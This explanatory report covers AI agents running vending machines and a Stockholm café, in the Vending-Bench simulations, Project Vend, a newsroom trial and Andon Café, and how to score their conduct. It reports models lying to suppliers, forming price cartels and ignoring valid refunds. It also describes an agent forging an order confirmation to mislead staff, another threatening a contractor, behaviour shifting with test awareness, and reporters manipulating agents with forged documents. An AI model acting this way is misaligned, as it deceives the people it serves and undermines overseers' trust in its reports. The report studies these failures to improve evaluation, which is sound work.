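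Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. Despite this misconduct, it finished below Opus 4.7 in the single-player test and behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. In other, internal Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison is only suggestive.

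In July, Claude Opus 5 was both profitable and dishonest. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented competitors' quotes, broke 11 truces with rivals and paid out $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. Its rival GPT-5.6 Sol broke two truces, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how it proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 no longer made false promises of refunds. The Japanese news site TechFeed notes that it ignored valid complaints instead, which left its balance just as high.

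In the podcast, Petersson had called the problem almost exclusive to Claude and said OpenAI's models were moving in the right direction. That pattern ended in September, when GPT-6 Sol lied and didn't pay for goods. Over the year, conduct and money had no fixed relationship, so a model's balance alone doesn't show how it behaved. GPT-5.5 earned well with little misconduct, Fable 5 earned less with more misconduct, and Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol profited while lying.

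### Does the prompt explain it?

One defence of the models is that their instructions encouraged this conduct. Anthropic called the wording "unusually direct in inviting single-minded optimization", though it was not certain how much the wording mattered. It warned developers to be more careful with such prompts for Opus 4.6 than for earlier models. Another defence is that the models had reason to think nobody would get hurt. Claude World notes that the agent referred to "in-game time" and called its world a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Petersson compares the conduct to killing a character in a video game, which few people worry about. Andon Labs wrote in February that it was not particularly concerned about the conduct because the agent had reason to think it was in a simulation.

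Petersson replies that many owners will give their agents aggressive instructions, and that an agent should not do something wrong just because its instructions leave room for it. Research on people supports the first point. In 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, described in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, people cheated more when they could delegate the act to an AI, especially when they could set a broad goal without asking for anything dishonest. "Maximize profits" is that kind of goal. The comparison with video games also assumes that a model can reliably tell a game from a real shop, which nobody has established.

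Andon Labs told Latent Space that the misconduct stopped when it instructed models that it would score them only on ethics, and that prompts between the two extremes produced intermediate amounts. The founders gave no figures, so it is unclear how much an ordinary instruction, such as "run this profitably and treat customers fairly", would reduce misconduct. A milder goal alone does not prevent it. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a study by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School in which 20 models ran simulated vending machines with the aim of maximizing profit. The researchers neither told the models to cut corners nor forbade it, and found a "broad pattern" of misconduct that included denied refunds and price-fixing.

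An agent's conduct depends on the model as well as the instruction. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade between AI-run firms, a GPT-6 Astra agent with a revenue target proposed that it and another firm buy each other's coffee at an absurd price to inflate both firms' sales. A second GPT-6 Astra agent took part in such a scheme in every run. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target and always declined.

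The evidence on how awareness of testing affects behavior seems contradictory at first. When Andon Labs added a line to the Vending-Bench prompt saying that the agent was in a simulation and its actions affected no one, the agent behaved worse. But Opus 4.6 also behaved moderately worse in Anthropic's automated safety audits when researchers suppressed its internal signal that it was being tested. To suppress the signal, they used the difference between the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described an ordinary conversation. The model's misbehavior increased most in helping people with harmful requests, and the effect on unprompted deception was smaller.

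The two results are compatible if the model distinguishes the belief that someone is checking its behaviour, which would encourage caution, from the belief that nobody real is affected, which would remove a reason for caution. This is an interpretation, and the experiments used different tasks. If it is right, an agent could behave worse or better in a vending simulation than it would in a real shop, depending on which belief is stronger.

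An agent may also recognize a test without mentioning it. In trials by the UK AI Security Institute, whose results Anthropic published, Opus 4.6 brought up the possibility of a test in only 2.3% of interactions. When the institute showed it a single interaction and asked whether it was a test, it correctly identified 45.5% of the tests. Andon Labs is trying to make agents less suspicious by copying a real business's history into a simulation and having the agent continue from there. Petersson reports that agents then show much less sign of suspecting a simulation, particularly in the first few turns. A few turns may be enough to test a refund decision, though not a year of trading.

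### What a scorer would have to add

The simplest fix is to subtract what the agent still owes from its balance, as in the last row of the table above. This requires deciding which complaints are valid, which is easy in a simulation if the software records which items were faulty. A refund should count as owed if the item was faulty, whether or not the agent promised one. Otherwise a model that ignores complaints, as Opus 5 did, would owe nothing.

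Subtracting withheld refunds from the score stops the agent from profiting by them but gives it no reason to pay. The adjusted score in the example is $5,650 either way, and the agent still saves time by not replying. Evaluators should count token costs, but doing so strengthens the incentive to ignore customers. Soltes and Jung charged their agents for tokens, and the agents went from weighing each refund to dismissing most requests, often without review. To cancel this incentive, the penalty for ignoring a valid claim has to exceed the refund plus the cost of handling the claim. For a $3.50 refund that costs $1 to process, the penalty has to be more than $4.50.

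False quotes and cartels create no debt that can be subtracted from profit, so they need a conduct log. Each entry would record what the agent said or did, which email or payment is the evidence, who was affected and, where possible, how much money the agent made from it. The log should give rates as well as counts, because an agent that sends more emails has more chances to collude. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but Andon Labs found that it also coordinated prices more than twice as often per email as Opus 4.8.

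The drawback of reading the logs is that a run produces far more text than people can check. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the company could not keep up with every message and action by hand, even for its small network of real vending machines, and used other AI models to watch the agents. These models raise false alarms, as Claude Code did, and presumably miss things too. People would have to check a sample of the logs, including some in which the AI model found nothing.

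Penalties would make the score account for misconduct. Shi and colleagues use them in AutoVend, where they fine the agent for expired goods and tell it about the fines in advance. But misconduct can still be profitable if the agent is unlikely to be caught. If it expects a $20 fine for withholding a $3.50 refund and a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected cost is only $2. Larger fines would deter more misconduct, but the evaluator may learn little from them about how an agent behaves when it expects no punishment. Andon Labs noticed that Opus 4.8 tended to decline unethical acts to avoid consequences that might be programmed into the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons.

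If a lie disqualifies a run, the evaluator doesn't have to put a dollar value on it, because no amount of profit can make up for it. But one false sentence would cancel a year of trading just as a year-long cartel would, and a mistaken flag could erase a $15,000 result. Disqualification can also distort averages. If a model cheats in its three most profitable runs out of six, the mean covers only the three runs in which it didn't cheat, so the evaluator has to publish the share of disqualified runs next to the mean. The evaluator should settle the list of disqualifying acts before the first run, and a person should confirm each violation in the emails and payment records before throwing out a result.

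## Office vending machines run by AI in 2025

When AI agents ran real vending machines for Andon Labs in 2025, customers cheated the agents more often than the reverse, unlike in Vending-Bench 2, where agents cheated customers to make money. Customers talked the agents into discounts, free snacks and, in one case, $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The machines were in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where many customers enjoyed testing what they could trick an AI model into doing.

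The first machine opened in Anthropic's San Francisco office as part of Project Vend, a joint experiment with Andon Labs. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that they built the first version in about three days by reusing the Vending-Bench code and replacing the simulated parts. They expected the agent to study sales data and pick snacks, but employees could also message it on Slack, a workplace chat service, and began ordering strange things.

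### What the agent controlled and what people did

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes phase one, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

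Andon Labs' staff did the physical work, such as filling the refrigerator, and played the part of the wholesaler. Claudius had an email tool for contacting suppliers, but the tool could not send real emails, and nobody told the agent that Andon Labs was answering.

The agent's bank account was an entry in Andon Labs' database, Axel Backlund said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview with the founders. Customers' card payments appeared there. Staff checked every big purchase and let most through, though Backlund said they would stop something like a $6,000 titanium cube. The balance therefore depended on which costs Andon Labs chose to enter, and these checks limited how much the agent could lose on a single order.

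According to the instructions, Andon Labs charged Claudius an hourly fee for physical labor but answered questions for free. Anthropic published the instructions with a placeholder instead of the hourly rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the fee reduced profits. The free answers are a bigger problem for judging the agent, because an agent that asked a person before every decision would have the same labor bill as one that decided everything alone.

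### Why phase one lost money

The shop's net worth fell during phase one, and metal cubes caused the steepest drop. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense and expensive metal, and others then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a large number, and offered them for less than it had paid. Futurism, citing Gideon Lewis-Kraus of *The New Yorker*, reports that the tungsten sale cut the shop's net worth by 17% in one day. ITC.ua's *Claude the chatbot ran a convenience store for a month* puts the month's loss at $200, but Anthropic's own text gives no total to check this against.

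Anthropic links the drop in net worth to the purchase of the cubes, which would be odd if Anthropic valued stock at cost, as the original Vending-Bench did. Suppose, using invented prices, that the shop buys ten cubes for $80 each and offers them for $60. If the cubes are valued at cost, the shop's net worth stays the same when they arrive and falls by $20 with each sale. If they are valued at the expected sale price, it falls by $200 on the first day. Accountants normally use the lower of the two values, which here is the sale price, so the owner would see the loss sooner.

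Discounts caused smaller but more persistent losses. Customers talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, then used them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense because almost all its customers worked there, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. If the shop buys an item for $7 and prices it at $10, a 25% discount cuts the profit from $3 to 50 cents.

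Claudius also took payments through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time it told customers to pay an account it had made up. Anthropic doesn't say how many customers tried to pay that account or whether any money went to the wrong person. If a customer took the goods and paid the wrong person, the shop would lose as much as if the goods had been stolen. If the payment failed, the main loss would be the time people spent sorting it out.

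Some of the worst decisions did not appear in the accounts. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which costs $15 online. Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, so it missed a profit of about $85. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator that had the same drink for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. Anthropic found only one case in which Claudius raised a price because of high demand, when a type of citrus fruit went from $2.50 to $2.95.

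A business can also come close to running out of cash without its net worth falling. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent in one of the real deployments that tried to buy five items at roughly $500 each with only about $1,600. When the purchase failed, it bought three and had around $100 left. If the shop values those items at cost, its net worth hasn't changed, but it can barely pay for its next delivery of snacks.

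On March 31, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another company to restock the shop. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It recovered after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. The Cognitive Revolution's guests recalled that the episode lasted more than 36 hours, and Anthropic doesn't fully understand what triggered it or why it ended. The episode probably cost little money, but an outside contractor might have taken the threat seriously and left.

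Claudius did some parts of the job well. It quickly found suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk, started a pre-order service when a customer suggested one, and refused requests for harmful items. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but that better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

### What changed in phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports on phase two. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had software to track customers, suppliers and orders, and its stock list always showed what it had paid for each item. It could compare suppliers' prices and delivery times with a web browser, and it could send payment links and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that it would always check with a person before a purchase.

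In phase one, Claudius tended to answer a request at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. New instructions gave it a procedure that required it to research both before replying, which led to higher prices and longer waits. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes. Andon Labs also let several copies of the agent handle different Slack conversations at the same time while sharing some memory, because the founders had found that a single agent struggled to handle ten requests at once.

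Claudius also got a boss, a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales goals and was supposed to stop Claudius from giving money away. The CEO refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A full refund on a $10 item costs the shop as much as 20% discounts on five such items. Anthropic doesn't give dollar totals, so it isn't clear that the CEO saved money.

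The CEO's messages are also a poor source for the shop's accounts. In one, it gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20, and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap was actually $12,350.80. The $63.55 error does little harm, but an evaluator who copies figures from an agent's messages will copy its mistakes. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours, which added to the token cost but produced no sales. Anthropic suspects that the business started making money despite the CEO.

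A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise. Anthropic thinks it helped more than the CEO did, partly because it had a clearly separate job. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's charts show a profit margin of over 40% on branded stress balls, the most popular product, and a 50% loss on each branded hat. The business also grew to four machines, adding a second in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

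### How far the losing weeks disappeared

Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin were "largely eliminated" as phase two went on. According to The Decoder, the chart behind this statement shows heavy losses in April and May 2025, then a profit every week from October. That makes about eleven profitable weeks before Anthropic published. This is a real improvement, but rare, expensive failures may not occur in so short a time.

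The chart combines all locations, so profits in San Francisco could hide losses in London. In November, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, told CBS News that Claudius had "lost quite a bit of money" because employees kept scamming it. This may not contradict the chart, which shows profit week by week. A shop can make a profit every week in October and November without recovering what it lost in the spring. In December, Anthropic joked that its shop was expanding abroad before it could reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. The Decoder went further than Anthropic in stating that the business "is now profitable".

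The model, tools, instructions, management and number of sites all changed within a few months, so it is hard to tell which change caused the improvement. Anthropic kept altering the setup and admits that there is no clear boundary between the two phases. Its explanation, that procedures and tools mattered a great deal, is plausible, but a newer model may also be better at following a procedure. Separating the two effects would require running the old model under the new rules, or the new model under the old ones.

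Customer behavior also changed. Anthropic notes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Fewer requests for discounts would have improved the results even if the agent had stayed the same. With four machines, Anthropic could have tested some of this by running different setups at the same time and rotating them between sites, so that no setup always had the easiest customers.

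### What "profitable" left out

Anthropic's chart shows a profit but doesn't list every cost behind it. The table lists the main costs of running the shop and what Anthropic and Andon Labs have reported about them.

| Cost | What the companies report | Charged to the shop? |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | The agent paid for its stock | Yes |
| Filling the machines | Hourly fee in the phase-one instructions | Apparently in phase one, unclear in phase two |
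| Advice to the agent | Free in the phase-one instructions | No |
| Premises | Space in Anthropic's offices | No rent mentioned |
| Token cost | Nothing | Unclear |
| Laser etching machine | Andon Labs bought it | Unclear |
| Building tools and rewriting instructions | Staff of both companies did this | Unclear |

Some types of tungsten cube became profitable, which Anthropic says was much easier once Andon Labs could engrave them itself with a laser etching machine. If the shop didn't pay for the machine, the profit on each cube leaves out a set-up cost that any other seller would have to recover.

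The cost of human labor could easily exceed the profit. If the shop had reached the CEO's target of $15,000 in quarterly sales, with the 50% margin the CEO demanded, its gross profit would have been $7,500. At an assumed $20 an hour, that would pay for 375 hours of help, or about 29 hours a week across all the machines. If an engineer provided the help at $100 an hour, fewer than six hours a week would leave nothing to pay for tokens. Anthropic doesn't report the hours, but it says the agents "still needed a great deal of human support".

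Some of that support was delivering goods and stacking shelves, which any vending company has to pay for. The rest was preventing or correcting the agents' mistakes. An employee proposed a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January at 65 cents a pound. The CEO agent, Seymour Cash, supported it until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote on the CEO's name, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had become the actual CEO, and the project's overseers had to put Seymour Cash back in charge. These people may have prevented fines or disputes that wouldn't appear in a profit chart.

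The location helped too. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that a vending machine in a good place gets customers even if its manager is terrible, whereas a new online store might get none. Claudius had a steady supply of curious, well-paid customers and no need to advertise. Customers could also tell it what they wanted to buy, which removed much of the guesswork from stocking the shop. But Anthropic gave away drinks next to the machine, and customers noticed high prices. One complained on Slack about paying $15 for 120 grams of Swedish Fish candy.

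Running a machine in a public place would bring other costs. Petersson told Latent Space that the founders wanted an office partly because they expected people to vandalize a public machine. Anthropic's results are therefore a fair guide to how the agent handled orders and prices in a friendly office, but they don't show that an independent vending company could cover its costs.

### Seven machines and $14,000 in sales

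Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes the wider business at the end of August, before the run of profitable weeks began. By then the company had installed seven machines, tried six AI models, and served more than 500 people. The report lists over $14,000 in "total sales (not profits)", an average of about $2,000 per machine since opening, or $28 per customer. Seymour Cash's sales target for a single quarter was higher than that total.

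Andon Labs states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its staff. This is more informative than the sales total because it shows that the agents fell short even with help. The agents could also pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and restocking, but the report doesn't break down how much they paid or how many hours staff spent on corrections.

The agents tended to put pleasing people ahead of making money. Andon Labs found that it helped to remind them of their profit goal and ask whether a plan was feasible. Well-meaning customers sometimes did this for free, which gave the shops a cost advantage they would probably lose elsewhere.

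The report's most extreme example is a "Happy Hour" during which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold everything for $1. A customer whom the report calls Mark found nothing he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. Another customer, Ben, then asked for a thousand of these credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit, but after Ben told it to do the math correctly, it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit.

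Moments later, it let Ben pay for the $1,000 purchase with the credits he had just bought. The table shows the deal with the credits valued at face value.

| Step | Cash received | Credit owed | Cash minus credit owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben agrees to pay $1,000 for the credits | $1,000 | $50,000 | −$49,000 |
| Ben pays with $1,000 of credits instead of cash | $0 | $49,000 | −$49,000 |
| Ben uses $13 of credits for other orders | $0 | $48,987 | −$48,987 |

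If Ben had paid in cash, the bank balance would have risen by $1,000 and the deal would have looked like the shop's best sale. Only an evaluator who recorded the credit as a liability would have seen the loss. The last step seems to leave the shop $13 better off, but the shop still has to buy the goods Ben ordered.

Andon Labs calls the result a direct loss of $49,000. That is the face value of the credit, but honoring it could cost the shop more or less. At normal prices with a 50% margin, the shop could supply $49,000 worth of goods for $24,500. At Happy Hour prices, Ben could have ordered almost 49,000 items of any value. The agent had already agreed to sell another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It later estimated that the goods it had promised during the Happy Hour would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40.

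The shop never paid anything like that. After a customer warned the agent about its finances, it asked Andon Labs for guidance. It reported a balance of about $1,001 and called Ben's $1,000 a major injection of cash, although it had let Ben pay in credits. If no cash arrived, the shop had only about $1. The exchange ended with the agent canceling Happy Hour orders, so that month's accounts may show very little of what happened. Canceling was the only realistic way out, but customers of an ordinary shop might have demanded the goods or gone to court.

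Human checks also prevented losses. Andon Labs' software originally identified customers to the agents only by their Slack names. People copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. A person still had to complete the purchase, so no order went through. Another agent tried to email MIT about licensing language-processing algorithms for a customer who claimed to have $1 million, but a reviewer blocked the message. An evaluator who looked only at completed orders would miss both mistakes.

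The agents also depended on people for routine tasks. Only Andon Labs' staff could issue refunds, and once they did not respond for at least half an hour while customers were waiting. The CEO agent filled its notes with all-caps text about a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many meaningless tasks. Andon Labs reports that in extreme cases this kind of escalation stopped agents from using their tools efficiently, so one person's short absence could disrupt the whole shop.

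Evaluators also can't rely on the agents to report what they have done. Backlund described an agent that falsely reported placing an order. When the staff asked for proof, it emailed itself a fake order confirmation and forwarded it to them. Andon Labs is unsure how many such false statements are deliberate, since an agent may have lost the correct information or failed to check. Either way, the customer doesn't get the order. Supplier invoices and delivery records are much better evidence than anything the agent writes.

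### The *Wall Street Journal* newsroom

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had grown used to Claudius and were attacking it less. Anthropic wanted a hostile environment that it did not control, so it lent a machine to *The Wall Street Journal* and let reporters test the setups from both phases. It had added no special defenses against manipulation to either setup.

According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, which summarizes the newspaper's story, the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. Within days, reporters persuaded it to announce an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" and cut all its prices to zero. It approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the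 team in charge ended the trial after three weeks.

*AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025) and Slashdot both report that the business finished more than $1,000 "in the red". This could mean that it lost slightly more than its starting money, or that its balance ended more than $1,000 below zero, for a total loss of over $2,000. Slashdot's headline mentions only hundreds of dollars. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), an interview with Joanna Stern, the columnist who led the trial, opens with a warning not to hire an AI unless "you want to lose a whole lot of money".

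The PlayStation costs several times the agent's $80 limit, so a person presumably had to approve the purchase. The agent still made a terrible decision, but the person who approved it contributed to the loss. A fair account of the trial would list purchases within the limit separately from those that a person approved. In a test meant to expose mistakes, people may approve purchases that a normal owner would refuse.

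The reporters then dealt with a version in which a CEO agent, Seymour Cash, supervised the other agent. They staged a boardroom coup with forged PDFs, which both agents accepted as genuine, so the CEO failed to provide an independent check. Anthropic had found the same weakness in its own office, where the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Slashdot's summary doesn't separate the losses of the two versions, so we can't tell from the total whether the CEO reduced them.

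Anthropic's employees had already obtained free goods and put a colleague in charge of the shop, and one member of Graham's team got $200 out of Claudius by claiming that it had promised a discount. The newsroom showed what happens when customers attack the whole business together and don't stop. Setting every price to zero empties the machine, a much larger loss than the few dollars from one person's discount. The forged papers also went further than a false claim in a chat, because they looked like the evidence a careful manager would ask for.

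Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Claude usually resisted tricks that took only one or two messages. When someone spent ten or more messages building up a false story, it always seemed to believe them in the end. A test that sends each trick once would therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

The founders disagreed about how typical such customers are. Petersson thought that if nobody knew an AI was running a machine, the simulation would predict its results better than the machines at AI companies did. Backlund replied that people will try to fool any AI agent they can chat with. Both could be right, since an ordinary snack machine has no chat channel. For a shop with one, the profitable weeks at Anthropic show what happens when most customers don't try to fool the AI, and the newsroom shows roughly how bad the results can get. An owner would need to know how many customers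 of each kind to expect.

### Could people do much better?

In June 2026, Petersson told Lichtenberg that the machine at Anthropic had been doing so well after six months that it was getting a bit boring. After a year, he doubted that people could do much better. Lichtenberg describes the original idea as a business that an agent would run with no human input, but Anthropic's two reports show that people filled the shelves, approved purchases and rescued the agents from bad deals.

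Some evidence supports Petersson's view. The losing weeks stopped about six months after the spring of 2025, and by 2026 the agents seemed to need less help. Petersson and Backlund told Latent Space that a newer Sonnet model was less likely to set prices too low, and that the two agents now divided the work sensibly. Claudius handled daily requests while Seymour Cash worked on new projects, such as selling mystery boxes. The agents could also buy goods from Amazon through a browser. They still made mistakes. For example, Claudius once completed an order just as Seymour Cash was telling it not to.

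The agents may also have become harder to fool. Before the conference where Petersson spoke, *Fortune* journalists used AI to forge a letter on hotel stationery and sent it to an Andon Labs agent called Vendo, which rejected it. *Wall Street Journal* reporters had succeeded with forged documents months earlier. But this was one forgery in a different setting, and Vendo also mishandled several genuine orders during the same test. Petersson said that agents do well with one task but struggle with a hundred at once, which matters for a shop that takes requests from a whole office.

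Neither interview includes financial accounts for the machines. A host on Latent Space said the business was now profitable, and the founders did not object, but nobody said whether that counted the cost of labor and tokens. Petersson runs the company that builds these systems, so he has an interest in their reputation. His company's untested estimate of $63,000 for a strong human strategy in Vending-Bench 2 makes AI agents look less capable by comparison, but the simulation differs from an office in many ways.

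The claim could be true without being very impressive. Backlund said in 2025 that any adult could run a vending machine, and that even a simple program could do it by checking what sells and sending automatic orders. If the job is that easy, a competent agent and a competent person will earn about the same, because a small office refrigerator can bring in only a limited amount of money. They would then differ in how much they cost and how often they fail badly. Evidence from 2025 suggests that a person running the same machine would have been very unlikely to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000.

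## Andon Café in Stockholm: strong first sales and what they cost

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm's Vasastan district on April 18, 2026, and put an agent called Mona in charge. A café is harder to run than an office vending machine because it pays rent and wages, much of its stock spoils within days, and it needs permits before it can sell anything. According to Lichtenberg, Lukas Petersson said at a *Fortune* conference in June that agents do better in simpler operations, and that a café, with its contractors, baristas and city regulators, is messier than a vending machine.

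### What Mona decides

Andon Labs signed the lease, then handed it to Mona, an AI agent running on Google's Gemini model, along with some starting money. Hanna Petersson told Brooks that the instructions were basic. Mona was to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself, and ask for new tools if it needed them.

Mona did much of the opening work well. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, wrote the menu, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also advertised for staff and interviewed them by phone or video call. About 30 people applied, Nextgov/FCW reports, and Mona chose Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years, over applicants with PhDs. An owner would otherwise have spent weeks on these jobs or paid someone to do them, but sales figures and bank balances don't show the value of that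 work.

According to Business Today, Mona wakes about every 30 minutes, reads its messages, makes decisions and goes dormant again. The baristas handle whatever happens in between. One visitor emailed Mona to say the sign was so small that he had walked past the entrance twice, and he got no answer while he was there.

### The café's figures by date

Journalists reported on the café's finances several times in 2026, using a different measure almost every time. One of the earliest reports, NDTV's *From Hiring Baristas To Creating Menu, This Stockholm Cafe Is Completely Run*, is a story by the news agency AFP about the opening week.

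| Date (2026) | Reported figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 15 | Starting stake of 300,000 kronor | Nextgov/FCW |
| Late April | 50 to 80 customers a day | NDTV |
| Early May | Sales of 44,000 kronor ($4,659) in 14 days | PYMNTS |
| May 11 | Sales of over $5,700 since opening; under $5,000 left of $21,000-plus | Brooks |
| June | 18,486 kronor left of 300,000 | Nextgov/FCW |
| November | Fewer than ten purchases on most days | Tuutti |

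Sales seem to have slowed after the first two weeks, when they averaged $333 a day. Brooks's total, published ten days later, was only about $1,040 higher, which is $104 a day. The drop may have been smaller, because Brooks may have obtained the figure some days before publication. If it covered only five extra days, sales in those days averaged about $208 a day, still well below the opening rate. The PYMNTS headline's claim that "business boomed" is therefore true of the first two weeks at most.

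The starting sums don't match either. $21,000 is roughly 200,000 kronor at the exchange rate PYMNTS used (about 9.44 kronor to the dollar), a third less than the 300,000 on the café's wall screen. Exchange rates can't explain a gap that large. Andon Labs may have added about 100,000 kronor between the two reports, or the smaller figure may leave out some of the original money.

How fast the café was losing money depends on whether Andon Labs put in more. In May the café had less than about 47,000 kronor. If nobody added anything, it lost at most 29,000 over the next month or so, or about 1,000 a day, which is unremarkable for a new café. If Andon Labs put in another 100,000, the café could have lost as much as 129,000, or more than 4,000 a day, which would be alarming.

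The coverage leaves it unclear what the screen shows. NDTV describes it as showing revenue and the balance, whereas Business Today calls it a "live profit counter". Paying a deposit lowers the balance but not profit, so a customer could draw quite different conclusions from the screen depending on which description is right.

### What the first 44,000 kronor included

Two unusual deals, together worth about 12,000 kronor, may account for much of the early sales. A customer paid $952 for 300 codes, each good for one coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

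PYMNTS doesn't specify whether the 44,000 kronor includes these payments. If it does, they make up 27% of the total, and ordinary sales were about 32,000 kronor. The customer count doesn't show which figure is right, because both give a believable average for a place where many people buy a single coffee. With 50 to 80 customers a day for two weeks, the average is 29 to 46 kronor per customer if sales were 32,000, and 39 to 63 if they were 44,000.

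If the total includes the deals, the café may not yet have earned most of the money from them. It sold the codes for about 30 kronor per coffee, and it owes a drink for each one until a customer redeems it. The naming deal runs for about 91 days, so the café had earned at most 460 of its 3,000 kronor after two weeks. In total, the café had earned between about 32,460 kronor, if customers had redeemed no codes by then, and about 41,460, if they had redeemed all of them.

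The table shows how much this could change the result. The two sales figures are based on the assumptions that the total includes both deals and that customers had redeemed no codes. All the costs are assumptions: goods at 35% of ordinary sales, one barista on duty for six hours a day at 220 kronor an hour including employer taxes, and rent of 1,000 kronor a day.

| First two weeks, in kronor | Counting all 44,000 | Counting only earned sales |
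|---|---|---|
| Sales | 44,000 | 32,460 |
| Goods | −11,200 | −11,200 |
| Wages | −18,480 | −18,480 |
| Rent | −14,000 | −14,000 |
| Result before waste and tokens | 320 | −11,220 |

With these costs, the café either breaks even or loses more than 11,000 kronor, depending on how it treats the two deals. A different rent would change both results by the same amount.

The codes also make later weeks look worse. Each time someone redeems one, the café uses beans, milk and a barista's time but receives no new cash. A few of these customers may also buy a bun, which is presumably why a café might like such a deal, but others would have paid for their coffee without a code.

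Mona also has to keep its side of the naming deal. When the Nextgov/FCW columnist visited in June, most of the menu was unavailable and Mona had ordered no cinnamon buns. If the renamed pastry was also missing, the startup was paying for publicity it did not get and might reasonably have asked for a partial refund.

### Where the starting money went

Some coverage of the losses was as careless as the PYMNTS headline about the sales. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, wrote that Mona had spent over three quarters of its budget by "buying needless supplies". Landymore was summarizing reporting by Brooks, who had attributed much of the spending to one-time set-up costs.

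The supplies can't have cost nearly that much. The baristas display the strangest ones on what Grzelczak calls a wall of shame. The known items include 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves, four first-aid kits, 120 eggs, 10 liters of cooking oil, 9 liters of coconut milk and a large stock of canned tomatoes. Even at 10,000 kronor, which is probably too high, all of this would have cost about $1,060, or 7% of the $16,000 that had gone by May.

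The $13,000 deposit is a much more likely explanation. Mona identified it as an urgent task when it read the lease, so it was probably the landlord's security deposit. If Mona paid it from the café's account, it accounts for about four fifths of the $16,000. Tenants normally get a security deposit back when the lease ends, minus any damage or unpaid rent, so the café would still own most of that money even though it couldn't spend it.

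The same adjustment applies to the screen's figures for June, when the balance had fallen by 281,514 kronor, or 93.8%. Counting the deposit, worth about 123,000 kronor, as an asset reduces the fall to about 159,000, or 53%, and some of that was spent on equipment the café still had. The figures also include the nearly five weeks between March 15 and the café's opening, when it had bills but no customers.

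This makes early trading look less disastrous, but still not good. If the café closes, most of the set-up money is lost, because used café equipment sells for much less than it cost and permits can't be resold. An owner deciding whether to open a second café would need to know the full set-up cost, but someone judging Mona's daily management should look mainly at what happened after April 18.

### Whether wages, rent and tokens reach the balance

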